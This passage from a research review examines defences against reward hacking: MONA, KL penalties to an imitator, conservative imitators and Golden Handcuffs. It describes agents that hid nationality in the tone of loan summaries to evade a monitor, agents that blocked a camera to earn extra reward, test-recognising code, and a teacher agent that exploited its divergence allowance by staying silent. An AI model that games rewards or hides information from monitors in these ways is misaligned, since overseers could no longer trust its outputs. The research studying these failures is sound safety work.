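The second experiment simulated loan decisions. The model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary learner avoided the penalties but still signalled nationality through the tone of its rewrites. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary learner's performance fell sharply. MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality,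 and the change did not affect their performance.

Camera Dropbox, the third experiment, takes place on a small grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box for another reward. MONA agents pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at least one horizon still gave good performance without hacking.

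The protection depends on approval being a prediction. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model finish the job and used the quality of its decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again encoded nationality in the summary's tone, because doing so led to better decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers ask whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, they ask whether it would help if the agent carried on. The researchers expect this version will often be the best choice. Overseers could also use a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without reporting the trick. Using simulated outcomes gives up more of the protection, and using real outcomes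 turns the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

This favours training an operator model on verdicts that people gave before the action ran. If a developer used hindsight labels like those in *Learning When and How to Intervene* as the approval in MONA, the agent would again gain from anything that produced a good-looking result.

MONA doesn't prevent bad behaviour within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The method also gives up good plans that the overseer can't follow. AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol baffled experts, and a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time probably didn't need the method.

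### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

The original Camera Dropbox experiment calculated approval exactly from a policy that already behaved as intended. To see what happens when approval is less reliable, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, built five approval models: exact, noisy, deliberately misspecified, a learned classifier, and a learned classifier with calibrated probabilities. The learned models score an action by subtracting the predicted probability that it belongs to a hack from the predicted probability that it belongs to intended behaviour.

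| Training method | Hacked | Did the task as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | Not reported |

The first two rows use results that came with MONA's published code, and the third uses results from Heath's own training. Heath gives rates only for the best learned version but reports that no learned version brought back heavy hacking. The usual problem was that agents failed at the task. If the three outcomes cover every case, the best learned version failed about 88% of the time.

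The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. More training might teach it either to do the task or to block the camera.

### Penalising distance from an imitator

Developers of language models often limit the search by penalising the agent for departing from an imitator. The agent then maximises

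E[*R*] − λ KL(agent ‖ imitator),

where *R* is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the KL divergence. The imitator is usually a language model that has learned to predict text. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits the penalty.

The penalty protects more strongly against behaviours that the imitator gives a lower probability. If the imitator gives a behaviour a probability of *p*, an agent that makes it certain incurs a penalty of ln(1/*p*). That is 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a one-in-a-thousand behaviour and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million behaviour. The penalty is infinite only if the imitator gives the behaviour a probability of zero.

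A learned imitator rarely assigns zero probability to an action the operator would never take. Suppose the operator would never delete a shared branch, but the imitator gives this a probability of 0.001 because the record doesn't rule it out. An agent that matches the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the operator, KL(agent ‖ operator), is infinite. Ordinary training doesn't correct this, since it reduces the divergence in the other direction, KL(operator ‖ imitator).

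### Why the penalty is weak in new situations

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, shows how an ideal Bayesian imitator makes this problem worse. The imitator gives an initial weight to every computer program that might predict the trusted person's actions, and halves that weight for each extra bit of the program's length.

For every program that predicts the person well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event *E* happens and then switches to a plan with a very high reward. If *E* has never happened, the record fits both programs equally well. Suppose the switch adds Δ bits. The imitator must then keep at least 2^(−Δ) of its weight on programs that switch, so once *E* happens, an agent can follow the high-reward plan at a total cost of at most Δ bits. The proof gives

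Δ = *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v*ξ) + *d*.

*K* is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises something, *U* is the agent's objective, *v* is the level of reward it aims for, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant *d* covers the code for finding the plan. If Δ were 20, the agent could abandon human-like behaviour altogether while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats, however long the agent then ran.

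The theorem requires *E* to be unprecedented, and the bound is tightest when *E* is simple to describe, such as the first time a repository has no branches. It also assumes a penalty on the agent's total divergence over its lifetime. It proves only that a high-reward policy with a small divergence penalty exists. For that policy to be dangerous, the agent must be able to find something like it, and the reward must be flawed enough that nearly maximising it leads to a bad outcome.

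More data helps very little. As the record grows, it covers more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented event tends to be more complicated. But the researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

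The result is a warning against assuming that a better predictor makes a better safeguard, although nobody can build the ideal imitator and neural networks may not favour short programs as it does. Using a different measure of distance does not necessarily solve the problem either. The researchers prove that with total variation distance, which measures differences in probability directly, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the agent has a perfect model of the trusted person.

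### A teacher who says nothing

To test part of this argument, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a separate model rated the reply. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

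The agents learned to leave many of the teacher's turns empty, and the 20-nat agents did so more successfully. An empty student reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5, so the agents received a steady reward when both sides stayed silent. They used much of their allowance in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining allowance. In longer conversations with the same allowance, silence was at least as frequent.

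A total of 10 nats over a 256-token conversation is only 0.04 nats per token, which would look like close imitation, so the researchers advise developers to watch the total. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the original Mixtral teacher beat the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons, and the 10-nat agents beat them in 82%.

An allowance of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour with a 1-in-22,000 chance certain. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer, without having measured it, that the agents were further from real people than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't show that the plans with the highest rewards are generally simple, which the theoretical argument also depends on.

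### A more cautious imitator

The proposed remedy is to measure divergence from the conservative imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. As long as the true operator is among its plausible models, it never makes an action more probable than the operator would, so

KL(agent ‖ conservative imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ operator).

An agent that stays within its allowance for the conservative imitator therefore stays within it for the operator too. If the operator would never delete a shared branch, deleting one exceeds any finite allowance. When the plausible models disagree too much, there may be no action within the agent's allowance, and it then has to ask for help.

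The remedy still fails when all the plausible models are missing the same fact, and no one knows a practical way to compute the imitator. The researchers suggest approximating it with several models, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on that without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

Commenters on LessWrong objected that the plan in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* stops working when people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One said they might well reward a system for curing malaria even if some of its steps made no sense as human actions. The researchers accept that such a penalty could limit superhuman performance.

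*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) later applied the same caution by combining several models and abstaining when they rarely agree on an output. If two of three models are safe and their outputs overlap by at least 20%, the chance of abstaining after 50 attempts is at most 0.5%. With ordinary language models, however, the overlap may shrink exponentially as the text gets longer.

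*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the divergence penalty and makes the agent avoid novelty. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but always assigns some probability to a huge loss. If that loss is −999 and the agent sees a 0.2% chance of suffering it from now on, its expected reward is at most 0.998 − 0.002 × 999 = −1, and control passes to a trusted mentor. The mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the human in the Atari experiments had to recognise every catastrophe.

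Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the possible loss is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause a given simple event, so it won't cause a catastrophe that its mentors always avoid. The required loss doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. The agent also performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times in the long run, while handing control to its mentors less and less often. But it treats good and bad surprises alike, so it may be unable to achieve anything beyond its mentors' abilities. The agent isn't computable, and the work includes no experiments.

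### One operator or many raters

The theorems about imitators and mentors can apply to a single operator, because they don't depend on how many people supplied the trusted behaviour. The experiments, however, don't test a model of one operator. Mixtral learned from text by many people, MONA's approval came from automated judges or exact calculations, and Heath's classifiers learned to recognise intended and hacked behaviour in a game.

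Other evidence on the divergence penalty comes from reward models, which usually learn from the ratings of many people. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can work well when very large rating errors are extremely rare. When they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), an agent can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original model. For example, raising the probability of a one-in-a-million action to one in a thousand increases the divergence by only about 0.006 nats. If the reward model overrates that action by 10,000 points, the average reward rises by about 10, although the agent behaves as before 99.9% of the time. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have the safer kind of error. This failure also requires a score with no upper limit, so it can't happen when the score is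 a predicted probability of approval, which can't be wrong by more than 1.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that agents did better without a divergence penalty than with one when the reward model had been trained not to overrate unfamiliar answers. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a small language model was trained on scores from a program that graded code. When it trained without a safeguard, it exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases. A stronger divergence penalty reduced the exploitation, but it also kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so the model gained little from training.

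These results don't show how large a penalty one operator's model would need. A single operator supplies far fewer examples than a pool of raters, so more of the agent's options will be unfamiliar to the model. An imitator whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty will then assign more probability to actions the operator would never take, and a search will be able to exploit those actions at a smaller penalty.
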